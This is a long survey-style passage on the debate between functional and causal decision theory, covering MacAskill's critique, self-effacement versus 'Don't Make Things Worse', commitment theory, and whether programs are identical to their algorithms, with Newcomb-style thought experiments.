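MacAskill nonetheless credits FDT's supporters with asking what sort of agent to become, a question he thinks academic decision theorists neglect. He proposes to answer it without giving up the usual standard for acts. Under his *global expected utility theory*, whatever kind of thing is being evaluated, the right one is the one that maximises expected utility. The theory extends global consequentialism to decision theory, and MacAskill prefers the version that measures expected utility as CDT does.

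He illustrates it with the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is the right act, but it may be right to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance if other people can tell what one is like or will deal only with those who have cooperated before. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a woman will play ten such games with different strangers, each of whom can read her disposition and will cooperate only with a cooperator. She gets 20 if she is a cooperator and 10 if she is a defector. But in any one game, once the stranger has chosen, defecting would give her 1 more than cooperating. Global CDT therefore implies that each act of cooperation is wrong even though being a cooperator is right.

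MacAskill makes similar points about blackmail and Parfit's traveller in the desert. He rejects Parfit's phrase "rational irrationality" for these cases because no single thing is both rational and irrational.

MacAskill claims that global CDT "can get everything we want", but it does not give FDT's supporters everything they want. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that someone is about to copy and set against its copy in a single prisoner's dilemma. Under CDT, the program should make itself a cooperator before the copying, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, it has no reason to do so, because changing itself will no longer affect the other program. Under global CDT, a cooperative disposition is therefore right before the copying and wrong afterward. MacAskill can reply that the disposition really does lose its good effects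 once the copy exists. Under FDT, the timing makes no difference, because the two programs will reach the same decision about whether to change.

### Policies judged by the prior

Commenting on a draft of MacAskill's note, Abram Demski said that FDT is supposed to do well in expected utility as judged by the prior for the decision problem, meaning the probabilities that hold before the agent has observed anything. MacAskill replied with the example of someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found she prefers hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility by her prior, but she should obviously choose hummus.

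In comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski replied that one should use the prior to judge *policies*, which assign a choice to each thing the agent might learn. Suppose that before tasting the sandwiches, she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she prefers avocado to hummus, and that the sandwich she prefers is worth 10 to her and the other 6. The policy of always taking avocado is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. The policy of tasting both and then taking the one she prefers is worth 10. The second policy is therefore better by the prior, and under it she takes hummus now that she has found she prefers it.

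In ordinary cases like this one, judging policies by the prior leads to the same choice as acting on one's latest information. The choices differ when somebody predicts what the agent would do with the information. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the policy of leaving the $1,000 is worth $990,010 by the prior, but taking both boxes pays more once the agent sees the million. Demski accepts that an agent should sometimes knowingly take the worse option, even in MacAskill's case, where that option is a box with a bomb in it.

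This reply supplies a definition that Yudkowsky and Soares left out, and Demski agreed that they should have included one. He thinks the definition is exact for the broad class of problems that can be written as single-player games, and that unfair problems cannot arise in that class. He concedes that it doesn't cover multiplayer games or uncertainty about mathematics, which were the cases the paper had concentrated on.

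Demski also suggested that FDT could evaluate the output of an algorithm for a particular input, instead of a procedure. An output is much smaller than a procedure for a whole lifetime, so MacAskill's point about heuristics has less force against it. The suggestion also raises a problem for MacAskill's own view. If global CDT covers everything one can evaluate, it covers outputs too. Changing the output in Newcomb's problem would change what a predictor who runs the same algorithm foresees, so "one box" may be the right output even though taking both boxes is the right act. Jack at Chartres could at least try to follow his interest and still leave the choir screen in time, but an agent can hardly output "one box" and then take two, because the act is just the output carried out.

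### Where the charge succeeds

Defenders of FDT at the institute have also replied that they mainly want a criterion of rightness. On their account, the word "functional" means that the theory is about which choice an agent makes in which situation, and leaves open how she reaches it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* supports this, since it describes a standard that nobody could use as a method. Levinstein and Soares support it too, saying that FDT prescribes acts even though it evaluates them by supposing something about the algorithm.

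FDT can evaluate acts indirectly and still be a rival to CDT. Rule-consequentialism evaluates acts indirectly too, yet it disagrees with act-consequentialism about whether Hooker's employee should lie to her boss. Similarly, FDT and CDT disagree about whether an agent should take one box or two. One reader of MacAskill's note restated FDT as the view that the right act is the one that would be chosen by the agent CDT would recommend building. This view is a criterion of rightness for acts, whether or not it is a good one.

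Philosophers had proposed similar criteria before FDT. Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had not mentioned Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* or Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. If FDT confuses acts with procedures, so do those works. MacAskill therefore contrasts FDT too sharply with academic decision theory, although his contrast fits CDT and EDT.

Some of what Yudkowsky and Soares write is nevertheless about procedures. They say that a rational agent follows a procedure for working out which of its own outputs would be best, and that FDT yields "a concrete step-by-step procedure that one can follow". They also say their equations for all three theories can serve as constraints on an agent's hypothetical reasoning, as advice, or as algorithms. Their equation for FDT has the agent suppose that *FDT* gives a certain output. This makes sense for someone who already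 decides by FDT, but a predictor who studies the habits of a person who chooses out of habit has no reason to consider what FDT would output. The more general formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus* avoids this problem because it refers to the agent's own algorithm, whatever that is, so it can be used to assess people who have never heard of FDT.

The charge does most damage to the argument from utility. Following FDT's procedure makes people rich, but only in some environments, and this is a fact about the procedure rather than about individual choices. To conclude that one-boxing is correct, one also needs a premise like Gauthier's, that choices are rational because the disposition or procedure behind them is. Demski openly accepts such a premise. He writes that the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should take the best actions, and that distinguishing these levels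 clarifies the argument without blocking it. Yudkowsky and Soares did not defend the premise separately, and a follower of CDT can accept all their figures for the winnings and still reject the premise. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledged that they did not yet know, formally, "what optimality consists in". One answer is to judge policies by the prior, but anyone who already sees the million can still ask why she should choose by probabilities she no longer holds.

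## Self-effacement against knowingly making things worse, 2019 to 2026

A causal decision theorist who evaluates acts separately from decision procedures can consistently hold that two-boxing is correct but that people should become one-boxers. Critics of this view think a correct theory should not advise its followers to decide by some other theory, while defenders think it should never require people to harm themselves knowingly. Between 2019 and 2026, both sides came to see that these demands conflict.

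### Newcomb's problem before and after the forecast

Suppose a 99 per cent accurate predictor will examine an agent tomorrow and then fill the boxes. Today she can still change how she will choose, and so affect what the predictor finds. CDT counts this effect, so it assigns the two procedures the same values that FDT assigns the two choices, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

If a pill would turn her into a one-boxer, CDT recommends paying up to $979,000 for it.

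After the predictor has filled the boxes, taking both always adds $1,000. An agent who took the pill is 99 per cent confident that the million is there, so she values one box at $990,000 and both at $991,000. Under CDT, it is therefore irrational for her to take only one box, even though she paid to become disposed to do so. CDT is self-effacing in such cases, but a self-effacing theory can still be true, as Parfit argued.

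### A procedure with a starting date

CDT recommends the procedure whose adoption would have the best effects. That procedure is not FDT, because adopting a procedure cannot affect what a predictor learned about the agent earlier. Supporters of FDT call the recommended procedure "Son-of-CDT".

Suppose the agent adopts it on a Monday. One predictor scanned her brain on Sunday and another will scan it on Tuesday. Both are 99 per cent accurate, and on Friday she will face a pair of boxes from each.

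| | Scan on Sunday | Scan on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Can Monday's change affect the forecast? | No | Yes |
| Her choice on Friday | Both boxes | One box |
| Expected amount | $11,000 | $990,000 |

A comment on Joe Carlsmith's *Can you control the past* (2021) describes two imaginary believers in CDT, Alice and Bob, who end up in this position. They decide to commit to one-boxing in case they ever meet a predictor, but they will take one box only if the predictor studied them after they changed their theory.

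The date matters because causes come before their effects. If the second predictor waited until Tuesday but worked from a copy of Sunday's scan, the agent would take both boxes there too. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who exploits this by obtaining an agent's original source code before the agent has a chance to change itself. Becoming an agent that refuses to pay would not alter what the blackmailer works out from the old code, so CDT gives the agent no reason to change, and it pays.

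The procedure is not arbitrary by CDT's standard, because it takes account of the agent's influence exactly where she has some. But it is odd that two agents with the same goals and beliefs can face the same boxes and choose differently because one of them changed her procedure a week earlier.

### The bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains a case meant to show that FDT has a worse problem. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will slowly burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, forecast her choice by running a simulation of her. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted she would take Right, and put nothing there if it predicted she would take Left. Only one of its forecasts in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) is wrong. According to a note, the predictor expected her to take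 Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and knows that nobody will ever predict her choices again.

CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 for Right. FDT recommends Left, because if her decision function's output were "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have produced "Left" too, the Left box would have been empty, and she would have saved $100.

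This is a good policy when judged by the prior. Let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as this death.

| Policy | Expected loss before she knows the forecast | Loss once she sees the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | D × 10⁻²⁴ | D |
| Take Right | about $100 | $100 |

The policy of taking Left is better unless D is more than $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If D were $10 million, the risk would cost her $10⁻¹⁷. People who cross a road to save a few dollars accept a far greater risk of death than one in 10²⁴, even if they would say that no sum could make up for their death.

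Demski compares a person who complains about the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and now calls it foolish because he lost. He adds that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some way that agents come to face it, and should judge them by how well they deal with that whole process.

Critics of FDT think the odds no longer matter once the agent sees the bomb. MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that if an agent knows for certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings the most utility. Expected utility is a way of dealing with uncertainty, and she has none. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, argues similarly that the rarity of the situation is irrelevant to someone who is in it.

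Demski's comparison also overlooks that the gambler has nothing left to decide, whereas the agent can still save her life for $100. She is more like a gambler who has lost an excellent bet but could leave without paying. The quality of the bet explains why he made it, but leaves open whether he should pay.

### Two attempts to repair the case

One reader of MacAskill's note pointed out that its objection to FDT works only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb in Left. If the simulation shows her an empty Left box, she takes it. The real agent, who sees a bomb, is then responding to a different input, so her choice has no bearing on the forecast. She can take Right, and FDT does not recommend burning to death.

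Some supporters of FDT say that in that version the agent cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, choosing Left does her no lasting harm and saves the real person $100. Bentham's Bulldog answers that one can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so any conscious agent knows she is not the simulation. A self-interested simulation would also have no reason to care about the real person's $100. Another reader noted that the predictor might not need a simulation. The defence therefore covers only some versions of the case, and only agents who care about their copies.

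Bentham's Bulldog also describes a case in which the agent is not unlucky. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor, who is 99.9 per cent accurate, wakes only the people who, by the forecast, will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no further benefit. If waking is worth W and the leg is worth L, the policies are worth

cut: 0.999 × (W − L)

refuse: 0.001 × W.

Cutting off the leg is the better policy unless losing it would cancel about 99.9 per cent of the value of waking up. Almost everyone who wakes has the disposition to cut, so Demski's comparison with a lost bet does not help. The case has the same structure as Parfit's traveller in the desert, with a leg in place of the fare. Anyone who thinks that the traveller should pay and that the sleeper should keep the leg has to find a difference between the cases other than what each person gives up.

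### Garfinkel and Bensinger

In late 2019, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued about such cases online with Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Garfinkel leaned towards CDT as a criterion of rightness. He accepted that agents who decide by CDT earn less over their lives than agents who use certain other procedures, and so should not use it to decide. But this refutes CDT as a criterion only if the correct criterion never implies that agents should not decide by it. Garfinkel called this premise "No Self-Effacement". He saw no more reason to accept it in decision theory than in ethics, where few philosophers think that utilitarianism is false merely because people do better when they don't calculate. He had more confidence in a rival principle, "Don't Make Things Worse", according to which it is not rational to take a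 decision that will definitely make things worse.

The two principles conflict when a useful procedure sometimes leads to a harmful act. In the bomb case, committing to Left before the forecast would save the agent $100 at a negligible risk, so the commitment seems rational. No Self-Effacement then implies that taking Left is rational even when she can see the bomb, while Don't Make Things Worse implies that it is not. She could avoid the contradiction by denying that such commitments are ever rational, but then she would also have to refuse the pill that is worth $979,000 to her in Newcomb's problem.

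Bensinger argued for rejecting Don't Make Things Worse because following it as a general policy makes things worse, and CDT itself recommends dropping it for future dilemmas. An agent who has adopted the successor that CDT recommends already takes one box from the Tuesday predictor, which definitely costs her $1,000. She has lost the feature that made CDT attractive, and she still forgoes the Sunday predictor's million. Bensinger saw no reason for her not to adopt UDT completely.

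Garfinkel replied that he had never called the successor's choices rational. Under CDT they are irrational, as Don't Make Things Worse requires, even though the decision to adopt the procedure is rational. Bensinger could use those choices as an objection to CDT only by assuming No Self-Effacement, which was the point in dispute. Garfinkel also questioned whether the successor earns less. By definition, adopting another procedure would not cause more good. Another procedure does better only if one also counts benefits that the agent's adopting it does not cause.

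Bensinger suggested comparing the utility that agents actually obtain on average, since each theory defines expected utility differently. Garfinkel objected that a reckless gambler who gets lucky is not more rational than a prudent one who loses. This objection is not decisive, because luck evens out over enough agents. But an average does not separate what following a theory causes from what merely accompanies it, a distinction CDT and its rivals disagree about.

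### What the intuition is about

Garfinkel supported his position with a harsher version of the bomb case. A predictor who errs about once in a trillion forecasts puts a million dollars in a transparent box if he expects the agent to open it, and a bomb if he does not. The agent sees a bomb and could leave and return to her family, but she opens the box and dies. Garfinkel found opening the box deeply irrational, but he thought it quite sensible for her to have taken a pill beforehand that would make her open it, since the pill would very probably have made her rich. The father in Schelling's example, who took a drug to make himself irrational, had also acted rationally in taking it.

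Another participant doubted that people's intuitions distinguish so neatly between acts and policies. It sounds just as plausible that such decisions are bad policy, or that a rational person would not take them, until one thinks about Newcomb's problem. CDT satisfies only the version of the principle about single decisions, so perhaps this should count only partly in its favor. Garfinkel answered that his own intuition was about single decisions.

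Arif Ahmed has challenged the usual argument for two-boxing in a similar way. As Schwarz explains in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, that argument rests on the principle that nobody should choose an act when they know of a specific alternative that would leave them better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single choices also supports it for sequences of choices, and that CDT appears to violate the version for sequences. In the case of Eve's apple, for example, each piece she takes improves her position, but she knows that she would have been better off taking none. A defender of CDT therefore has to explain why it can be rational to knowingly make things worse through a sequence of choices but not through a single choice.

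Bensinger traced the intuition to the feeling of getting away with something, which an agent has when she resolves to take one box and then grabs both at the last moment. But her change of mind is part of the process the predictor studied, so she was a two-boxer all along. He compared a good decision rule to a factory robot whose designer accepts a few failures because it works well in 99 cases out of 100. Garfinkel took this to mean that an agent whose choice is already settled could not have chosen otherwise, which he noted would undermine every claim about what she should have done, including FDT's. Bensinger replied that he didn't mean this, since a determined decision is still a decision. His explanation shows why planning to switch at the last moment fails, but it is less helpful to an agent who can see that she is in the hundredth case.

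### Whether one criterion has to be correct

The participant who had questioned Garfinkel's intuition also asked why any single criterion had to be correct. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One can respond by giving up the idea of a perfect voting system, and perhaps one can likewise give up the idea of a single correct criterion of rightness. If everyone agrees that CDT never makes things worse and that UDT is the better general policy, it is not obvious what they still disagree about.

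Garfinkel thought it conceivable that no criterion is correct. But people often find that two properties they expected something to have are incompatible, and drop one while still believing in the thing itself. Someone might conclude from the existence of evil that God cannot be all-knowing, all-powerful and all-good, yet still believe in a God who lacks one of these attributes. Or they might realise that a politician cannot be both hopelessly incompetent and the author of a successful long-term plot, without doubting that the politician exists. The other participant replied that we have independent evidence that the politician exists, whereas the expected properties may be all we have to go on with "the correct criterion", and that the word "rational" may cover a jumble of overlapping ideas that sometimes diverge.

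Bensinger asked what would make Don't Make Things Worse correct. A claim about carbon atoms is correct if it matches the world, and a claim about chess is correct if it follows from the rules. A principle of choice might be correct because it expresses something people ultimately care about, or because it helps them get what they care about. He doubted that people care enough about feeling causally effective for the first explanation to work, and he thought UDT does better on the second. Garfinkel admitted that he had only intuitions to offer at this point. But Bensinger's second test is not neutral, because someone who separates standards from methods will say that it tests a principle as a method rather than as a standard.

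Without some restriction, No Self-Effacement rules out every criterion. In MacAskill's world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, FDT would require its followers to stop believing it if they could, and the same could happen to any other theory. Supporters of the principle therefore have to limit it to "fair" problems, but there is no agreed definition of "fair". Don't Make Things Worse needs no such restriction, since an agent can always avoid the acts it forbids.

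### The great commitment

Bentham's Bulldog revived the dispute with an essay in the summer of 2026. Besides discussing the bomb, the essay attacks the claim that FDT earns its followers the most. It argues that in medical cases like Nozick's gene, EDT's followers have the best average health, yet supporters of FDT do not conclude that EDT is right. The example works only if people who follow EDT's advice are less likely to have the gene. If the gene is equally common among followers of every theory, EDT's followers merely give up something they enjoy.

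The essay also considers cases where the predictor runs a program similar but not identical to the agent's. FDT's advice then depends on what the predictor's program would have produced if the agent's had produced something else. If statistical correlations determine this, FDT gives the same advice as EDT in the gene cases, which FDT's supporters want to avoid. Bentham's Bulldog sees no other way to determine it and concludes that FDT gives no definite advice in almost any case. *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply by a published decision theorist, accepts that FDT may be underdefined but holds that well-defined variants can achieve its purpose.

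Elias Schmied (2026) proposes a compromise in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. (LessWrong is the online forum where much of the discussion of FDT takes place.) Everyone agrees that an agent who can commit in advance to ignoring a blackmailer should do so if the blackmailer will foresee it. Schmied suggests generalising this by committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and calls the result "the great commitment". An agent who makes it will act as FDT recommends without having to believe those acts are rational. Decision theory would still cover which choices are rational, while commitment theory would cover how we should "force our future selves to be irrational".

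Schmied retells the bomb case from this point of view, with two changes. In the new version, taking Right sets off a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up, and the predictor forecasts what the agent will do when she sees the real bomb, which removes the doubt about the simulation. The agent weeps, rages at the predictor and lunges for Right, but finds she cannot betray her past self. She takes Left and dies. The choice is as bad for her as before, but readers can recognise it as a kind of loyalty.

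MacAskill's global CDT already recommends useful dispositions. Schmied objects that it evaluates them one at a time and therefore fails in situations nobody anticipated. Suppose a predictor asks an agent for $100 and explains that she would have received $10,000 if a certain remote digit of π had been even and the predictor had expected her to pay when it was odd. The digit is odd. For someone who doesn't know the digit, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An agent who first considers the matter after learning the digit will see no benefit in a disposition to pay, because the digit could never have been even. If she made the great commitment earlier, it still applies to this case.

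### Replies to Schmied

Several readers doubted that they could keep such a commitment. One said they would give up a few hundred dollars for a past self but would not burn to death. Another was sure that a calm earlier self would have committed to staying alive. Schmied compares the commitment to resolving at night to get up early, and accepts that it is an empirical question whether the commitment would hold when life is at stake.

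A reader of Schmied's post supplied an alternative ending in which the agent sees the bomb and infers that her commitment was never firm. Suppose that before looking she is 99.9999 per cent confident that she would take Left on seeing a bomb. If she is right about herself, the chance of a bomb is 10⁻²⁴, and if she is wrong, a bomb is almost certain. After seeing one, she should therefore put the odds that she will take Right at about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻²⁴, or a million trillion to one. Anyone who sees the bomb has overwhelming evidence that she lacks the disposition whose value the prior calculation measured, although this does not settle which box she ought to take.

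Yudkowsky objected, in a comment on Schmied's site, that a CDT agent who makes a grand commitment ends up with CDT's successor rather than FDT. He said the agent therefore "loses all precommitment races", in which whoever committed first has the advantage. Schmied answered that this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been modelling them closely enough to tell a person who will make the grand commitment from one who will adopt FDT.

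Wei Dai, who had proposed UDT, objected to giving up the word "rational", because its core meaning concerns what people should do. Before conceding that people should make themselves irrational, Dai wanted to rule out a more elegant account on which they should always do what is rational. Schmied replied that rationality could instead be described as having two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai worried that this would win converts now but cause confusion later. Taking Left is also rational under one facet and irrational under the other, and Schmied does not say which should prevail. Schmied regards the framing mainly as a way to start a conversation. A sequence of posts, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, goes on to argue that the full theory is correct but requires controversial claims about what exists.

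### Where the two sides still disagree

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran responded to Schmied that CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT about which algorithm is. In Easwaran's words, "The rational decision algorithm to choose doesn't output the rational act." This would end the dispute if FDT's supporters accepted it, but Schmied answered that they regard the seemingly irrational act as the correct one. Yudkowsky answered that FDT is a theory about what to choose, because it takes the agent's algorithm as fixed and evaluates the possible outputs rather than comparing algorithms.

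Easwaran's position is consistent, but it is little help to an agent who became a one-boxer because CDT recommended it and now faces the boxes. If she can no longer bring herself to take both, CDT's verdict that she should comes too late to guide her. If she still can, and does so as CDT recommends, an accurate predictor will have foreseen this and left out the million, so she gets the million only if she does not do what CDT recommends.

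Schmied's idea of loyalty might give her a reason to leave the second box. If she values staying loyal to her past self at more than $1,000, taking one box is the best act even under CDT, much as MacIntosh proposed for Gauthier's agents. In the bomb case, she would have to value that loyalty more than her life. If she does not value it, the commitment explains why she takes Left but gives her no reason to take it.

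The disagreement is also about more than the meaning of "rational". Garfinkel thought that the rival criteria would in practice favour building similar procedures, and they do when the predictor scans the agent on Tuesday. If the scan was on Sunday, an agent with the procedure CDT recommends takes both boxes and expects $11,000, while an agent with FDT takes one and expects $990,000, provided the predictor used an accurate model of her decision function. Distinguishing acts from procedures cannot reconcile these recommendations, because both are about which procedure to have.

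## Agents that are identical to their algorithms, 2015 to 2026

Kenny Easwaran's remark that the rational algorithm does not output the rational act treats the algorithm and the act as separate things to choose. This is natural for people. Jack could decide to follow his interest around the cathedral and still walk away from the choir screen, and Schmied's agent lunged for the safe box before her commitment stopped her. A computer program has nothing to lunge with except its own code. One can therefore argue that for programs, the gap between judging acts and judging procedures closes:

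1. Everything a program does is an output of its code for some input.
2. There is no further agent behind the code that could depart from it.
3. So the program could have acted differently only if its code had given a different output for that input.
4. If its code had done so, every other process running the same code on the same input would have given the different output too.
5. So to judge the program's act is to judge its algorithm, including the algorithm's effects wherever else it runs.

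If the argument succeeds, a program cannot have the right disposition and still perform the wrong act, as MacAskill says people can.

### The software twins

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 version of the prisoner's dilemma involves an AI system that wants money only for itself and runs as a deterministic program, so the same inputs always lead to the same behaviour. The authorities copy it perfectly, put the two copies far apart and give them identical inputs, including a room with a whiteboard and some markers. Each copy can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself.

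Whatever one copy writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too. They could not write different things even if someone offered them ten million dollars to do it. Likewise, either both send the million or both take the thousand:

| | Other copy sends | Other copy takes |
|---|---|---|
| Send the million | $1,000,000 | $0 (cannot happen) |
| Take the thousand | $1,001,000 (cannot happen) | $1,000 |

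CDT recommends taking the thousand, because neither copy's choice affects the other's. Suppose a copy is 1 per cent confident that the other will send the million. By CDT's calculation, sending is worth $10,000 and taking $11,000. But the copy knows that it will get exactly a million if it sends and exactly a thousand if it takes. Carlsmith concludes that CDT is wrong, and that each copy in a sense controls the other without causing anything the other does. He adds that the copies need not be perfect, since their choices would probably still be strongly correlated if one wore a red hat and the other a blue one.

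### How much of the argument CDT can accept

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar criticism. They say that CDT requires an agent to imagine her physical act changing while her decision function stays the same, which is impossible for a program. Schwarz, in a reply that Bentham's Bulldog quoted in 2026, denies that CDT requires this. When a causal decision theorist considers what would happen if the agent took one box, the agent's decision function outputs "one box" in the imagined case too. Causal decision theorists can therefore accept that a program's act and output change together. They reject premise 4 because they hold fixed whatever the act does not cause, including the other copy's behaviour.

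This makes CDT consistent about one machine but awkward when there are two. A copy considering an alternative has to imagine its code giving one output here while the same code, on the same input, gives another output far away. A causal decision theorist can reply that people always consider alternatives by imagining a small local change and holding the rest of the world fixed. A commenter on the essay asked whether there is any fact about which imagined change is the smallest.

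Yudkowsky and Soares think this way of imagining alternatives also leaves agents worse off. In one of their cases, Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted perfectly where she will be. Someone offers to sell her, for $1, a coin whose toss even Death can't predict. Using it would give her a 50 per cent chance of surviving, which is worth $1,000,000 to her. If she follows CDT, she turns it down, because she treats Death's location as independent of her choice and so calculates that at least one city already offers her an even chance or better. A program that relied on its own random number generator would certainly die, since Death could predict the generator's output too.

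The case is a good reason to doubt CDT, but it does not prove premise 4 to someone who accepts CDT. Both sides agree that the software twins will match but disagree about whether a copy should rely on the match when it chooses, which is the original dispute about Newcomb's problem.

### One output and the whole function

An algorithm gives an output for every possible input, and a program's act is only one of these outputs. A reader who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* gave an example in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, staking $2 against the agent's $1. If the agent loses, it can pay or back out. If it wins, it can demand the $2, but the predictor pays only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after losing.

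| What the agent does after losing | Result if it wins | Result if it loses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | +$2 | −$1 | +$0.50 |
| Backs out | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A program that has just lost would save a dollar by backing out, but paying is part of the best function because a program that backs out never collects when it wins. Treating the program's act as its output doesn't remove this conflict. The output "pay" is wrong when judged by the information the program now has, even though the whole function is right when judged by the probabilities before the toss. This is Parfit's combination of a good disposition and a bad act, with the function as the disposition and the output as the act.

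Programmers can build environments that respond to outputs an agent never gives. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that stores a copy of the agent. At each step, the environment uses the copy to compute what the agent would have done given the same history with every reward set to zero.

A program could also exploit differences between its inputs. *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* considers an agent that can tell whether it is inside the predictor's simulation. The best function for this agent takes one box if it is simulated and both if it is real, which earns $1,001,000. Premise 4 does not rule this out, because the two runs receive different inputs.

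### Designers and running programs

Programmers choose code, although the argument can make it seem that a running program chooses its own. Which code is best depends on when the programmer chooses it. In Soares and Fallenstein's case of a program that plays against its own copy, a programmer who writes the code before the copying should make the program cooperate. A programmer who can alter one of the programs after the copying should make it defect. This alteration raises the program's score, whatever the other program does, because it makes the two programs different. Soares and Fallenstein accept both recommendations.

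The running program's position differs from both programmers'. The copying is over, so it cannot affect what the other program contains. Whatever it does, the other program will do too, so it cannot make itself different. Soares and Fallenstein think it should cooperate. Carlsmith stresses that the case for cooperating does not depend on any earlier commitment and is as strong after the copying as before.

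A designer can also spend years comparing programs, while the running program has to answer with the time and memory it has. A limited program usually cannot finish the extra computation needed to find a better program to become. *Pragmatic FDT* accepts similar limits. An agent may fail to notice that a process elsewhere matches its own, and assuming that it could always find such matches could lead to contradictions, for example if a match existed only when the agent could not find it. An agent may also be unable to produce the output it would most like. Parfit's traveller would do best simply to appear trustworthy, but a human traveller may only be able to make himself willing to pay, by concentrating on his gratitude to the driver.

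Foreseeing its own choice can make a program choose worse, as it did for the agent that knew every logical truth. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that programs with more realistic limits may have the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares show how a follower of EDT could keep choosing badly because of what she believes about her own choice. She can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would. If that happens, she will need a $1,000 check-up. If she knows that she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had hit her, and she would expect to lose $900 overall. She therefore takes the $1, which keeps her belief true.

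### The same function at a different cost

Even if judging an act were the same as judging a function, it would not be the same as judging a procedure. A function pairs inputs with outputs, and different procedures can work out the same outputs. Bubble sort and quicksort, two standard ways to sort a list, compute the same function. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, while quicksort divides the list into smaller and larger items and then treats each part the same way. For 1,000 items in random order, bubble sort makes about half a million comparisons and quicksort about 11,000.

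Two programs might both answer "one box" in Newcomb's problem, one after a second and the other after an hour. Their outputs are equally good, but the faster program is better if computing time matters at all. Functional decision theory (FDT) specifies the right output but not how to compute it, so an agent who accepts FDT still needs a decision procedure, just as a utilitarian does.

Russell and Subramanian built the delay into the function by defining an agent function as what the agent does at each moment, so that a slower program computes a different function. But two programs that always act at the same moments can still use different amounts of electricity. Someone who pays the bill has a reason to prefer the program that uses less, and cannot tell which one that is from the function the programs share.

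### Whether two machines run the same algorithm

It is unclear when two systems that are not exact copies count as running "the same code". MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one whose display differs only in that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reports the negative of the answer, so the two machines run different algorithms. But if people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill argues that nothing in the machines themselves settles which description is right. Whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and therefore what FDT recommends, would then depend on how someone chose to interpret the predictor's symbols.

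A broad definition of "the same algorithm" creates the opposite problem. Suppose two processes run the same algorithm whenever some mapping links the states of one to the states of the other. Part of the US economy might then happen to run the agent's algorithm, and she would have to consider how the economy would differ if she took one box.

Bentham's Bulldog repeated these points in 2026 and added a paradox. Two people are psychologically identical until they face each other in a prisoner's dilemma, in which the second person defects. If the first also defects, both have run the same algorithm, so it seems best for the first to cooperate. If the first cooperates, they have run different algorithms, so it seems best for the first to defect. The paradox does not arise for Carlsmith's twins, because if one defects, the other cannot cooperate.

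Some defenders of FDT reply that it isn't a problem if sameness depends on a choice of description. A reader of MacAskill's note called the two calculators isomorphic, which means one can translate between them without losing anything. If an agent says "two-box" and a French simulation of her says "deux boîtes", she can translate that too. The simulation may run at a different speed or use less power, but these differences don't affect what goes into the box.

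*Pragmatic FDT* builds a method of choosing on this idea. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for processes elsewhere that probably match her own, using the ordinary methods by which programmers check that two programs do the same thing. She departs from CDT only if acting on a match has a higher expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, let *q* be her probability that the predictor used a matching process. If so, assume that the forecast agrees with her choice. If not, her choice has no bearing on the forecast, and taking the second box is worth an extra $1,000. One-boxing is then better than two-boxing by

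*q* × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

so she should take one box if *q* is above 0.1 per cent. She can ignore the US economy, because nobody has given her a reason to believe in a match there that she could use.

This also weakens MacAskill's objection that FDT's advice could flip when a predictor becomes very slightly more sophisticated. If the change moves *q* from just below 0.1 per cent to just above it, the two options have almost the same value before and after. Another reader compared this to a traveller who switches hotels when one becomes slightly more expensive than the other.

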